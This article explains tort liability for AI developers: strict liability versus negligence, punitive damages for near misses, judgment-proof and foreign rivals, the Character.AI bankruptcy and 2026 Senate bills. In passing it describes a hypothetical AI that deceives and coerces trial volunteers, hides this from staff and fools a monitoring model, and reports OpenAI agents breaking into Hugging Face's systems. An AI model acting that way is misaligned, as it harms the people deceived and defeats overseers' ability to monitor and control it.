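# Ruinous legal liability and competition between cautious and reckless AI developers

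## What legal liability is and when it can ruin an AI developer

Legal liability is a duty, enforceable in court, to pay for harm done to someone else. In the United States, most rules on such harm belong to tort law, which judges have developed case by case and which varies somewhat by state. Tort law covers companies that train and release AI models, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, just as it covers drivers and drug makers. Liability becomes ruinous when it is large enough to bankrupt a company, or to force it to settle because it cannot risk losing. People who want AI developers to be more careful disagree about whether the threat of ruin helps. Developers compete, so a threat that affects only some of them may let the rest take over the market.

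### Why the law makes developers pay

An AI developer pays for its chips and staff, but neither it nor its customers pay for a stranger's loss if the model helps a criminal. Economists call such a cost a negative externality. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil 2024) treats this as the central problem of advanced AI, because training and releasing a model creates risks that the developer does not bear, including the risk of helping terrorists build a bioweapon. Damages make the developer pay for the victim's loss.

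Suppose a safeguard costs $1 million and cuts the chance of a $100 million accident from 3% to 1%. It is worth buying because it spares the public an expected $2 million. A developer that nobody can sue gains nothing from buying it except protection for its reputation. A developer that must pay for accidents saves the expected $2 million itself, so it has a reason to buy the safeguard. Money or time given up for safety in this way is usually called care. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) gives the standard result that, in an ideal world, a developer would keep adding care until the next bit of precaution cost as much as the harm it prevented.

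The result changes if the developer owns only $20 million. It cannot lose more than that, so the safeguard saves it only $400,000 and it does better to skip the expense. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof, because it cannot pay the full damages and so is not fully deterred by them. Every developer is judgment-proof against a large enough disaster. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) count this among the main limits of tort law. Weil, who disagrees with them about much else, accepts that ordinary damages cannot address what he calls uninsurable risks, which are harms too large for any developer or insurer to pay for.

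### Negligence and strict liability

Under negligence, a developer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a company's researchers, while testing a model, prompt it to write a computer worm. The worm escapes through a hole in the company's containment and damages millions of machines. The victims would have to show that the containment fell short of reasonable care. Courts judge that by precedent, statutes and expert opinion, and also by industry standards and customs, so what counts as reasonable for one developer depends partly on what its rivals do.

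Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was. If a user tells a model to make money and the model hacks into bank accounts, the developer would owe the account holders their losses even if its testing had been exemplary. American courts apply this rule to "abnormally dangerous activities", which LawAI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2024) defines as unusual activities that carry a high risk of harm even when people take reasonable care. Storing explosives in a town is a standard example. Courts could conceivably treat developing advanced AI as abnormally dangerous, but van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts are reluctant to add activities to this category.

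Product liability falls between strict liability and negligence. A seller is liable for injuries caused by a defective product, but states differ on which of the two their test for a defect more closely resembles. Courts also have not settled whether software is a product. According to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*, the court in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a teenager's suicide, ruled that a chatbot app could be a product and let the claim proceed.

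Legal scholars disagree about which rule suits AI. Weil prefers strict liability, because under negligence a developer only has to follow safety practices that already exist, and nobody yet knows how to make very capable systems reliably safe. A developer that expects to pay for all the harm it causes has a reason to look for better methods. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), defends negligence as the main rule, partly because it takes more account of AI's benefits to people who never pay the developer for them.

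The choice between negligence and strict liability also affects how much a developer does, not only how carefully it acts. Trout uses driving as an example, where the care level is how cautiously someone drives each mile and the activity level is how many miles they drive. Under negligence, a developer that meets the standard of care owes nothing, however many models it releases, while under strict liability every release adds to the damages it can expect to pay.

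### The damages a court can award

Compensatory damages pay victims for the harm they suffered. Weil imagines an AI system that runs a drug trial and, because it can't find enough volunteers, deceives and coerces people into taking part. If 100 of them each suffer $100,000 of harm, compensatory damages total $10 million.

Punitive damages go beyond the victim's loss, to punish or deter. Weil would use them to account for the uninsurable risks that compensation misses. Suppose the jury in the drug-trial case also finds that releasing so deceptive a system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected harm is $2 billion, and Weil would add that sum to the award, which comes to $20 million per participant, or 200 times the compensation. Weil acknowledges that current doctrine is an obstacle, because plaintiffs must normally prove malice or recklessness, and courts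 distrust punitive awards that are a high multiple of the loss. Weil argues that state courts or legislatures could change both rules. However, $2 billion would bankrupt many smaller developers, so they may be unable to pay an award meant to deal with the limits of bankruptcy.

Statutory damages are amounts set by law for each violation, which a plaintiff can claim without proving any loss. US copyright law, in *17 U.S.C. § 504. Remedies for infringement*, allows $750 to $30,000 per work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful. A developer that unlawfully copied 100,000 eligible books to train a model would owe at least $75 million on the ordinary scale, and up to $15 billion if the infringement was willful, even if the copying did not reduce sales. Samuelson and Wheatland, two critics of these awards, point out that the law gives courts little guidance on choosing an amount within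 the range, beyond telling them to award what they consider just. A company facing such a claim therefore has little idea whether the damages would bankrupt it.

### How an award leads to settlement or bankruptcy

Most individual claims would not trouble a large developer, but a class action can combine many of them. One or a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position, and if the judge agrees to treat them as a class, a single trial settles what the company owes all of them. Statutory damages are especially easy to total across a class, because nobody has to work out each member's loss. Writers sued Anthropic over pirated books in a class action for statutory damages.

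A company that loses at trial can appeal, but appealing costs money too. The winner can normally start collecting during the appeal unless the loser posts a bond. The bond may have to cover the whole award with interest, though many states now cap the amount. In 1987 the oil company Texaco, which was solvent and had billions in assets, filed for bankruptcy while appealing an award of more than $10 billion to its rival Pennzoil, largely because it could not post the bond that Texas law required. It later settled for $3 billion.

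Lenders and investors may withhold money before an appeal is decided. Loan agreements often let a bank stop lending, or demand repayment, once a large judgment stands against the borrower, and investors are reluctant to put in cash that will go straight to claimants. An AI developer that spends more than it earns depends on new funding, so even the prospect of a huge award can hurt it badly. A company that could not survive losing a case will pay to settle rather than accept even a modest chance of losing. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that the vast majority of viable tort claims settle before judgment.

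If an AI developer cannot settle the claims against it, it can file for bankruptcy. In the United States, a company that hopes to keep operating, or to sell itself as a going concern, files under Chapter 11 of the Bankruptcy Code. The filing halts most lawsuits against it. People it has injured usually become unsecured creditors. Lenders who hold collateral and the costs of the bankruptcy are paid first, and the injured people share what is left with suppliers and other unsecured creditors.

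Character.AI, the chatbot company in the *Garcia* case, went through much of this in 2026. Early in the year, it settled multiple lawsuits over teenagers' self-harm and suicide (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*). It filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on October 12, with more than $50 million of debt according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds" (CBS News, 2026, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*).

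Legal costs may have hastened Character.AI's bankruptcy, but the company would probably have failed without them. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that by the company's own account the business was unsustainable even without its legal problems. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), relaying Koebler's reporting on the chief executive's court declaration, gives peak revenue of $5.3 million a month from all sources, against $10 million a month for computing alone in 2025.

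According to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company asked the court for permission to sell its assets "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances". A buyer on those terms gets the technology without the old debts, but is liable for any harm it causes afterwards. In December a new company, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, won the auction for the platform, the brand and the AI models. Its bid was worth just over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney bid another $20 million, chiefly for a license to some of the technology. Investors had valued the whole company at $1 billion in 2023.

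The chatbots are to keep running under the new owner, without the accounts of users under 18, according to the company's own *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The sale still needs a judge's approval, with a hearing set for December 7 and 8, and 42 state attorneys general have objected to the terms for transferring users' chats. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*, wants the court to pause the sale of the models as well, until it knows whether the company built them from data it had no right to use. The early filings that Bot Mutiny reviewed did not settle how the court would treat the cases of the people suing.

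Bankruptcy can wipe out a developer's shareholders but leave its model in use under a new owner who bought it for a fraction of its former price. A ruinous award may therefore not take a dangerous system off the market.

### What makes a developer cautious or reckless

The dispute turns on how liability treats cautious developers and reckless ones, and these words need a meaning that does not depend on anyone's public image. A cautious developer tests its models for dangerous abilities before release and delays the release when the tests go badly. It installs safeguards against misuse and discloses the risks it finds. A reckless developer skips these steps or cuts them short. (In law "recklessness" is narrower, roughly the conscious disregard of a serious risk, and that is the sense that matters for punitive damages.)

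A company's description of itself is not evidence of whether it is cautious or reckless. Character.AI's chief executive said in the auction announcement that the safety of its community "has remained a priority" throughout the sale, weeks after dozens of attorneys general had gone to court over its handling of children's data. The same caution applies to Anthropic, which presents itself as safety-minded, and to its rivals. Conduct can also vary within one company. A developer may test thoroughly for bioweapons risk but be careless about where its training data came from, and a copyright award against it would then not indicate how safe its models are.

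### Absolute and relative burden

Which developers a rule helps in competition depends on how much it costs them compared with their rivals. A rule can be expensive for a careful developer and still help it, if it costs a careless rival more.

A developer's expected damages are roughly the chance that it causes harm, times the chance that a court can make it pay, times the award or the developer's assets, whichever is smaller. The table applies this formula to four hypothetical developers under strict liability.

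| Developer | Chance of causing the harm | Assets | Expected damages if the award is $10 billion | Expected damages if the award is $20 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, rich | 1% | $100 billion | $100 million | $200 million |
| Careless, rich | 3% | $100 billion | $300 million | $600 million |
| Careless, poor | 3% | $1 billion | $30 million | $30 million |
| Careless, beyond the courts' reach | 3% | $100 billion | $0 | $0 |

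Suppose the careful developer also spends $150 million on care that the others skip. With no liability, its costs are $150 million higher than each rival's. With awards of $10 billion, its total cost is $250 million, which is $50 million less than the careless rich rival's but $220 million more than the careless poor one's. If awards double to $20 billion, its total cost is $250 million less than the rich rival's and $320 million more than the poor one's. Larger awards therefore help careful developers compete with rivals that can pay them, but put them at a greater disadvantage against rivals that can't.

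Under a negligence rule, by contrast, if courts recognize care correctly, the careful developer owes no damages and trails the poor rival by $120 million, slightly less than it would with no liability. Liability puts it further behind only when it has to pay damages itself, whether because the rule is strict, because a court misjudges its conduct, or because the claim concerns something other than safety, such as copyright. The numbers are invented, and they leave out customers who would pay more for a safer model. But much of the disagreement about ruinous liability is about which row of the table a careful developer's real competitors belong in.

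Weil and other supporters of liability argue that it favors careful developers, because careless ones cause more harm and so pay more. Critics reply that ruinous awards fall hardest on developers that are visible, solvent, open about risk and within reach of the courts, and so help careless and foreign rivals. Others, including Trout, want to ensure that developers can pay for the harm they cause, for instance through compulsory insurance. Still others doubt that damages can be the main way to make developers careful, because they think the race to build the best model discourages care more than any lawsuit encourages it.

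## The case that liability favours careful developers

When nobody can sue, a careful developer is at a disadvantage because it spends money on safety that its rivals save. Supporters of heavy liability want to reverse this. Suppose two firms are about to release equally capable models, either of which could cause an accident that costs the public $100 billion. A safety program costs $1 billion and cuts the chance of the accident from 3% to 1%. One firm pays for the program and the other doesn't. Both could afford to pay for the damage.

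| Rule | Careful firm's expected cost | Careless firm's expected cost | Who is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | $1 billion (program) | $0 | Careless, by $1 billion |
| Strict liability | $2 billion (program plus $1 billion in damages) | $3 billion (damages) | Careful, by $1 billion |
| Negligence, if courts judge care correctly | $1 billion (program) | $3 billion (damages) | Careful, by $2 billion |

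Strict liability doubles the careful firm's costs, but the careless firm expects to pay three times as much in damages, which leaves its costs $1 billion higher than the careful firm's. The careful firm can use this advantage to charge less or buy more computing power. If the potential accident were a $200 billion one, the advantage would grow to $3 billion.

The law professor Gabriel Weil is the chief advocate of this approach. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, an interview with the podcast host Filan, he described liability as a "misalignment tax". AI safety researchers use "alignment tax" to mean the extra cost of building a system that reliably does what its developers intend, and Weil hopes the misalignment tax will be larger. In the example, the alignment tax is the $1 billion program, and the misalignment tax is the extra $2 billion in damages that the careless firm can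 expect.

An ordinary tax on large models would not have this effect. Carbon taxes work because a ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it. But two AI models of the same size can carry very different risks, so a tax on size would charge both firms equally and leave the careful one $1 billion behind. AI harms are also easier than climate harms to trace to one company. A flood victim would have to sue emitters all over the world, while someone whose bank account was emptied by an AI agent can often find out whose agent it was.

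### Why Weil prefers strict liability

In the table, the careful firm does better under negligence than under strict liability. Weil still prefers strict liability, because he doubts that victims could prove negligence often enough. They would have to identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented their injury, which is hard when nobody knows how to make these systems safe. If the careless firm's victims could prove fault only one time in four, its expected damages would fall to $750 million, less than the careful firm spent on its program, and carelessness would pay again. Negligence gives the careful firm a bigger lead than strict liability only if victims succeed more than two times in three.

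Courts also ask narrow questions about care. If a driver hits a pedestrian, Weil points out, the court asks whether the driver was speeding, drunk or texting, not whether the trip was worth the risk or a smaller car would have been enough. He expects that with AI, similarly, a court might ask whether a developer ran a standard test but is unlikely to ask whether the developer should have built that kind of model at all.

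Weil thinks product liability would not help much. The victim would usually claim that the model's design was defective, and would then normally have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the injury, which is close to proving negligence. Product liability also applies only to commercial sellers, so it would not cover a company that uses its own model internally. This gap matters when agents escape during a developer's own tests, as OpenAI's did in July 2026 when they broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face is a platform for sharing AI models.

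Weil sees some role for negligence. In his hypothetical example, Anthropic and Google DeepMind routinely take a precaution that Meta skips, and Meta's system then hurts someone. (This is not evidence about how any of the three behaves.) The victim could point to what the other companies did, so a careful developer's habits can become the standard that courts apply to its rivals.

Weil responds to the common worry that strict liability would hold back useful innovation by arguing that, properly applied, it discourages a project only when the risks exceed the expected benefits. But a developer that pays for all the harm and earns only part of the benefit might drop a worthwhile project, such as a model that speeds up medical research. Weil would address this with grants, tax credits and prizes for valuable work, rather than by excusing developers from paying for accidents. That depends on the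 government choosing the right projects to subsidize, and Weil accepts that people can reasonably dispute how well it does so now.

### Punitive damages for near misses

The two-firm example assumes that both firms can pay. Weil told Filan that insurance policies tend to cover at most around $10 billion, so a developer today could not buy enough cover for even the $100 billion accident. After a worse catastrophe, there might be no working courts. A developer's wish to survive is also too weak a deterrent. Weil imagines a company with a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world and a 50% chance of making $100 billion. The gamble has a positive expected value for the company but a negative one for everybody else.

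Weil would make the developer pay earlier, when a system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse. In the drug-trial case, the AI system misleads or coerces 100 people into taking part, hides its behavior from the staff, and fools a second AI model meant to monitor it. Those 100 people would get $2 billion on top of their $10 million in compensation, to reflect the 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. Weil argues that the people who deployed such a system probably could not have been confident that it would fail in so limited a way.

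The jury would have to estimate the risk that the developer should have seen when it decided to deploy that particular system, not the general risk of AI causing a disaster. That no catastrophe followed would not prove the deployment was safe. If better testing had cut the risk from 0.2% to 0.05%, the punitive damages would fall from $2 billion to $500 million.

Weil would also make the punitive award larger when preventing the small harm would have done more to reduce the risk of the large one. Suppose the developer could have protected the volunteers by having a nurse phone each of them to confirm their consent. That would have prevented the injuries but left the system just as deceptive, so the punitive award should be smaller. If the only good way to prevent the injuries was to make the system more honest, the award should be larger, because that would also have made a catastrophe less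 likely.

Weil's scheme depends heavily on how often dangerous systems cause a smaller harm before a catastrophe. The $2 billion award covers the whole risk only if a near miss is sure to come first. If only half of these systems led to a lawsuit over a smaller harm, developers would pay $1 billion on average for a $2 billion risk, and each award would have to be $4 billion to cover it.

It also needs a cutoff between risks that ordinary damages can cover and risks that call for punitive damages. Weil set the cutoff at $1 trillion in his original paper, but he told Filan that courts should probably start lower and let developers show that they can insure for more. A developer with a $100 billion policy would face punitive damages only for the risk of harms above $100 billion.

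The awards could be enormous even when the chance of disaster is tiny. A one-in-a-million risk of killing all eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. At $10 million per life, roughly the figure US regulators use, the punitive damages would be $80 billion. Courts tend to value lives somewhat lower, but the sum would still ruin most companies. Weil acknowledges that if the risk were high enough, even the award for the near miss would be too big to collect.

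### The insurance requirement

Liability can only influence a developer that believes it might cause harm. When Filan raised this problem, Weil called it "a fair critique" of liability without insurance. His example was Meta, whose chief AI scientist at the time, Yann LeCun, did not believe that AI threatened human survival. The threat of damages might slow developers that worry about catastrophe and barely affect those that don't, which would hurt careful firms in the short run.

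Weil would therefore require developers to insure their models before deploying them, with more cover for models that have more dangerous capabilities. A developer could insure itself if its investors put up enough capital. Otherwise it would have to persuade an insurer that the model was safe enough to cover at a price the developer could afford. Weil expects insurers to be more cautious than developers, because insurers lose money when they underestimate a risk. If insurers could tell the two firms in the example apart, they would charge the careless one at least $3 billion and the careful one about $1 billion. The careless firm would pay when it released the model, even if its managers thought an accident impossible.

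Compulsory liability insurance could work alongside a licensing system. A regulator would estimate the worst harm a model could do and set the amount of cover required, and the developer could release the model if it found an insurer. Weil trusts this arrangement more than a yes-or-no decision by the government. Whether insurers could price these risks is a separate dispute.

Weil opposes a cap on what developers owe. Van der Merwe and colleagues had suggested learning from the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which makes nuclear operators carry insurance up to a limit and passes the cost of anything worse to the public. Weil answers that a cap on nuclear liability leaves the main protection in place, because regulators know how to make plants safe. They have no comparable safety rules for advanced AI, so he wants developers or their insurers to keep bearing the cost of the worst accidents.

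### Due process, juries and warning shots

American courts are unlikely to adopt much of this by themselves. Weil considers strict liability a fairly modest step, since judges would only be adding AI to the activities they already treat as abnormally dangerous, but he does not expect them to take it unprompted. Punitive damages for near misses would be a much bigger change. Courts would have to drop the requirement of malice or recklessness and get around the Constitution's due process clause, which limits how far punitive damages can exceed the victim's loss. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few awards much above nine times the loss would be constitutional. That would allow roughly $90 million in the drug-trial case, where Weil wants $2 billion.

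Weil has some precedent on his side. In *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), the Supreme Court upheld punitive damages of $10 million on a loss of $19,000, and several justices pointed to the millions that the defendant's scheme could have cost its victim. But courts have not adopted a related proposal from 1998, when the economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argued that punitive damages should make up for the cases in which a wrongdoer escapes paying, whether or not it acted with malice. Weil told Filan not to expect judges to adopt his proposal either.

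Weil puts more hope in legislatures. A state could drop the malice requirement by statute, and a clear statute would give companies advance notice of what they might owe, which could address part of the due process concern. It would also influence developers before anyone was hurt. Test cases could take years, and Weil says the expectation of liability, more than the awards themselves, has to change what companies do. A state statute could still run into the constitutional limit, and Weil is only cautiously optimistic about that.

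Another objection is that juries can't estimate a 0.2% chance of something that has never happened. Experts disagree widely about the risk of an AI catastrophe, and each side would hire its own. Weil concedes that this is a formidable problem, but argues that regulators have a harder one. They must judge the risk before anything has gone wrong and also decide what developers should do about it, while a jury at least knows how the system failed. He adds that juries only need to be right on average, because a developer deciding what to spend on safety responds to the damages it expects.

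That last reply is weaker for ruinous awards. Suppose half of all juries would put the risk in the drug-trial case at zero and the other half at 0.4%. The average award would still be $2 billion, but a developer with $3 billion in assets would face even odds of paying nothing or going bankrupt. Since it cannot lose more than it owns, its expected payment would be only $1.5 billion. It might also settle a weak case to avoid the gamble. Juries may be wrong even on average, because seeing injured people and a system that had just failed could lead them to overestimate how dangerous it had seemed beforehand.

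A fixed formula would make awards more predictable. The economist Robin Hanson proposed one in which damages rise with the number of items a case matches on a checklist of ways AI could kill everyone. Weil finds that formula arbitrary, partly because many of the items are not yes-or-no questions. He would welcome a better formula written into law, but does not think anyone yet knows how to write it.

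The most serious objection is that huge awards for near misses, which people in AI safety often call warning shots, give a developer a strong reason to eliminate these small failures, and it might do so without making a catastrophe any less likely. For example, it could train a model never to deceive trial volunteers but leave the model's general willingness to deceive unchanged. Weil worries about this too. His adjustment for how closely the small harm is related to the large one would help, but the jury would have to make another difficult estimate. He also concedes that if developers expect few near misses, the threat of damages will be too weak and governments will need other policies.

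Recent events suggest that near misses do happen. At a Senate hearing on September 30, 2026, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing organization Apollo Research, said of that year's incidents with AI agents, "These are our warning shots." *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) also reports Senator Andy Kim's concern that many incidents may never become public. Weil's scheme can charge developers only for incidents that become public, and it would give them another reason not to disclose them.

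Weil also concedes that damages, though they make a developer pay for the accidents it causes, do not make it pay for the pressure it puts on rivals to hurry. Suppose Meta publishes a model and Chinese developers learn from it. OpenAI sees them catching up, takes less care, and releases a system that hurts people. OpenAI might be liable, but Weil does not think a court could plausibly hold Meta responsible.

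### Who now makes the case in Congress

Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, chaired the September hearing on AI agents that hack other people's computers. "If you break it, you pay for it," he said, according to Liu. Taken literally, that is strict liability. But Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Hawley also said the makers should be responsible if they built the product "in a reckless kind of way". Under that rule, a developer that had taken reasonable care would owe nothing, and one that had been careless but not reckless might owe nothing either. Most of Hawley's Republican colleagues on the subcommittee were more concerned about falling behind China.

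Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, came closest to Weil's position. By Liu's account, he urged Congress to consider strict liability for agents that injure or kill people or damage critical infrastructure. This is much narrower than Weil's proposal and would probably not have covered the Hugging Face break-in. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Ohm also suggested letting victims of AI hacking sue developers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. He thinks victims may already have claims under state negligence and product liability law, but he would rather have a clear statute than wait for courts to resolve the confusion.

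The hacking law is hard to apply to AI agents because it requires intent. Prosecutors must show that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorized, and nobody at OpenAI told its agents to break into anything. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson (2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*) that he would not bring such a charge under the present law. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who advises on AI, thinks the problem is shrinking, because only the first company whose agents broke into a system could say it didn't know they were capable of it.

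On October 1, the day after the hearing, Hawley and the Connecticut Democrat Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, wrote that the senators had introduced the bill, but LaCasse wrote a day later that they had announced plans to introduce it.

The bill would amend the hacking law, according to *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, a Taiwanese news report by 葉 (2026). A developer would face civil and criminal liability if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack, and did not put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place. Companies and people who operate agents would be liable if they knew that the agent would recklessly cause damage. Murphy said that executives could go to prison. Before the announcement, Roll Call reported that developers would be liable for "reckless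 design", which is a higher bar for liability.

On either account the bill bases liability on fault, so it belongs in the negligence row of the two-firm example. The careful firm would owe nothing if a court accepted its $1 billion program as reasonable. The words "should have known" would matter because without them a developer could avoid liability by never testing whether its model could hack.

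Hawley had earlier sponsored the AI LEAD Act with the Illinois Democrat Dick Durbin. It would classify AI systems as products and let people sue in federal court when a defective one harms them, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*. If judges applied the usual test for a defective design, victims would face the difficulty Weil sees in existing product liability law.

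*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the draft SAFE AI Act would add a regulator within the Commerce Department to set up evaluations of advanced AI, and would let the government block dangerous models. Weil told Filan that safety rules can be worth having as long as they do not displace lawsuits, and that any statute creating them should make that explicit.

The SAFE AI Act was still a discussion draft on December 4, 2026, and its sponsors, Representatives Don Beyer (D), Sara Jacobs (D) and Celeste Maloy (R), were circulating it for comment. It would not override stronger state laws, so a state that adopted Weil's rules could probably keep them.

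## The case that ruinous liability favours careless and foreign developers

In the two-firm example, strict liability put the careful firm $1 billion ahead because its careless rival could pay for the whole $100 billion accident. If the careless firm owned only $20 billion, it would still have a 3% chance of causing the accident, but its expected damages would fall from $3 billion to $600 million because it can't lose more than it owns.

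| Rule | Careful firm's expected cost | Careless firm's expected cost | Careless firm's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | $1 billion (program) | $0 | $1 billion |
| Strict liability | $2 billion (program plus $1 billion in damages) | $0.6 billion (damages) | $1.4 billion |
| Negligence, if courts judge care correctly | $1 billion (program) | $0.6 billion (damages) | $0.4 billion |

Strict liability now leaves the careful firm further behind than no liability would, whereas a negligence rule narrows the gap. A bigger accident would put the careful firm even further behind under strict liability. The critics' argument is therefore much stronger against strict liability than against damages in general.

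The careful firm still has a reason to stay careful, because dropping the program would save it $1 billion and add $2 billion to its expected damages. But a rival with less to lose can undercut it. Critics can point to five ways heavy liability gives careless or foreign developers this kind of advantage.

### Claimants sue whoever can pay

American injury lawyers usually work for a share of whatever their client recovers, often about a third, and pay the costs of the case upfront. A lawyer who wins a $10 billion judgment against a company with no assets may not even get those costs back. Lawyers therefore look for a defendant with money, even if a poorer one did more to cause the harm.

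People harmed by an AI product can often choose which company to sue, because several companies may have contributed to it. A startup might take a careful developer's model, weaken its safeguards with further training, and sell an agent that empties people's bank accounts. The victims could sue both companies. In some states, if a court holds both jointly liable, the victims can collect the full amount from either one, which must then pursue the other for its share. If the jury put 60% of the blame on the startup and the startup was bankrupt, the careful developer could have to pay all the damages. Many states now restrict this rule, especially for defendants with a minor share of the blame.

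### Claimants sue the best-known firm first

To win damages, victims have to find out whose model harmed them. That is easy with a famous chatbot and much harder with a model that an obscure company downloaded and altered. Some safety measures make a developer even easier to identify. For example, if a developer logs its agents' actions to catch misuse, those logs also connect it to the harm.

The first developer to be sued pays heavily to argue legal questions that no court has settled, while its rivals watch the case, change their practices and raise money.

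Anthropic's dispute with book authors is the nearest real example. In 2025 Anthropic became the first AI company to face a certified class action over training data. Obsolete's *Anthropic Faces Potentially “Business-Ending” Copyright Lawsuit* quotes Anthropic's lawyers calling the company the smallest of many developers that had used the same books. The lawyers had an obvious interest in saying so, but the far richer Meta had also used a pirate library, and internal messages indicated that Mark Zuckerberg had approved it.

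The case only partly supports this channel. Authors sued OpenAI and Meta a year before they sued Anthropic, so they began with better-known companies. But Anthropic was the first to face potentially ruinous damages, because the judge in its case moved quickly and thought the company's bulk downloading of pirated books suited a class action. Chance may affect which companies face ruin first as much as fame does.

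### Published risk findings become evidence

A careful developer tests whether its model can help someone make a bioweapon, then records and publishes the results. If the model later helps a terrorist, the victims' lawyers can show a jury that the developer knew about the danger and released the model anyway. A developer that never ran the test has no such document. This matters most for punitive damages, which normally require proof of malice or recklessness.

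This effect can occur even if every developer can pay. Suppose both firms in the example are rich and strictly liable, but victims still have to prove which model caused the harm. The careful firm's test reports and logs allow its victims to win every time, so its total cost is $2 billion. If the careless firm's victims win less than two times in three, its expected damages fall below $2 billion and carelessness is cheaper again. How often this happens depends on how courts treat safety documents and whether they also punish developers for failing to look for risks.

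### A setback sends staff, money and influence to rivals

AI developers pay many of their staff partly in shares, and a damages award that threatens the company makes those shares less attractive. Researchers may leave for a rival, and investors may follow them. A developer that has to cut its computing budget for a year could fall behind for much longer, because customers move to whichever model is best.

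Obsolete made this point about Anthropic in 2025, while authors were suing the company. Anthropic then had access to less capital than OpenAI, Google DeepMind or xAI, and Meta was offering researchers at rival companies pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. A multibillion-dollar loss could have made it hard for Anthropic to keep up. Anthropic later paid $1.5 billion to settle the case and continued operating.

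Outright failure would be worse. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, considers a developer on the verge of a major safety breakthrough when a damages award bankrupts it. Less scrupulous companies, including foreign ones, might acquire its staff and assets, which could leave the public less safe. Friedman supports heavy liability in general, so this is a concession, but it applies only to a developer whose survival is unusually important.

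Courts look to industry practice when judging whether a developer acted reasonably. If the developer with the most thorough tests disappears, that practice becomes laxer and careless rivals look more reasonable. Lawmakers also lose a company that could show them a precaution is affordable.

This channel requires somebody to decide which developer is worth saving, which is hard because any company facing a huge award can call itself the responsible one. A court deciding a copyright or injury claim has little way to check whether that is true.

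### Courts cannot reach some rivals

A foreign company may have plenty of money but no assets that an American court can seize. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan point out in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures* that economists had used the same terms for defendants who cannot pay and defendants whom nobody can catch, and they propose separating the two. The distinction matters for the size of awards because doubling the damages restores a rich company's incentive to be careful if victims catch it only half the time, but has no effect on a company that already cannot pay or one that courts can never reach.

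A careless developer that courts cannot reach at all expects to pay nothing under any liability rule. In the example, the careful firm trails this developer by $1 billion with no liability, $2 billion under strict liability and $1 billion under negligence. A negligence rule therefore neither harms nor helps the careful firm against such a foreign rival.

These rivals might include a Chinese lab with no American property, or an anonymous group that modifies an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run). But the careful firm loses business to them only if customers are willing to switch, and a foreign developer with many American customers has revenue in the United States to lose. How much a court could collect depends on the law of jurisdiction and on foreign judges.

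### Why a firm with little to lose skips care

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, set out the standard model of a defendant that cannot pay. A company spends *x* on care, which lowers the chance *p(x)* of an accident that does *L* of damage. Society does best if the company chooses *x* to minimize

*x + p(x)L*.

But if a company is judgment-proof, with assets *y* smaller than *L*, and cares only about its expected costs, it minimizes

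*x + p(x)y*

instead, and so spends less on care.

In Shavell's model, a company with very few assets takes no care under strict liability, and care rises as its assets grow. Under negligence, a company starts taking proper care at a lower level of assets than under strict liability, because proper care removes its liability instead of only making an accident less likely.

In the two-firm example, the $1 billion program cuts a firm's chance of losing its assets from 3% to 1% under strict liability, which is worth $1 billion only to a firm with at least $50 billion to lose. Under negligence, the program cuts the chance of having to pay from 3% to zero, so it is worth buying for any firm with more than about $33 billion. A developer with $40 billion would therefore buy the program only under negligence.

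This depends on courts being able to tell care from carelessness, which Weil doubts. If victims could prove fault only half the time, a careless developer with $40 billion would expect to pay $600 million and would skip the program under a negligence rule too.

Shavell also explains why a poor company is unlikely to buy insurance voluntarily. A fair premium for the careless firm's whole risk would be $3 billion, of which $2.4 billion would cover losses that the firm could otherwise leave to its victims.

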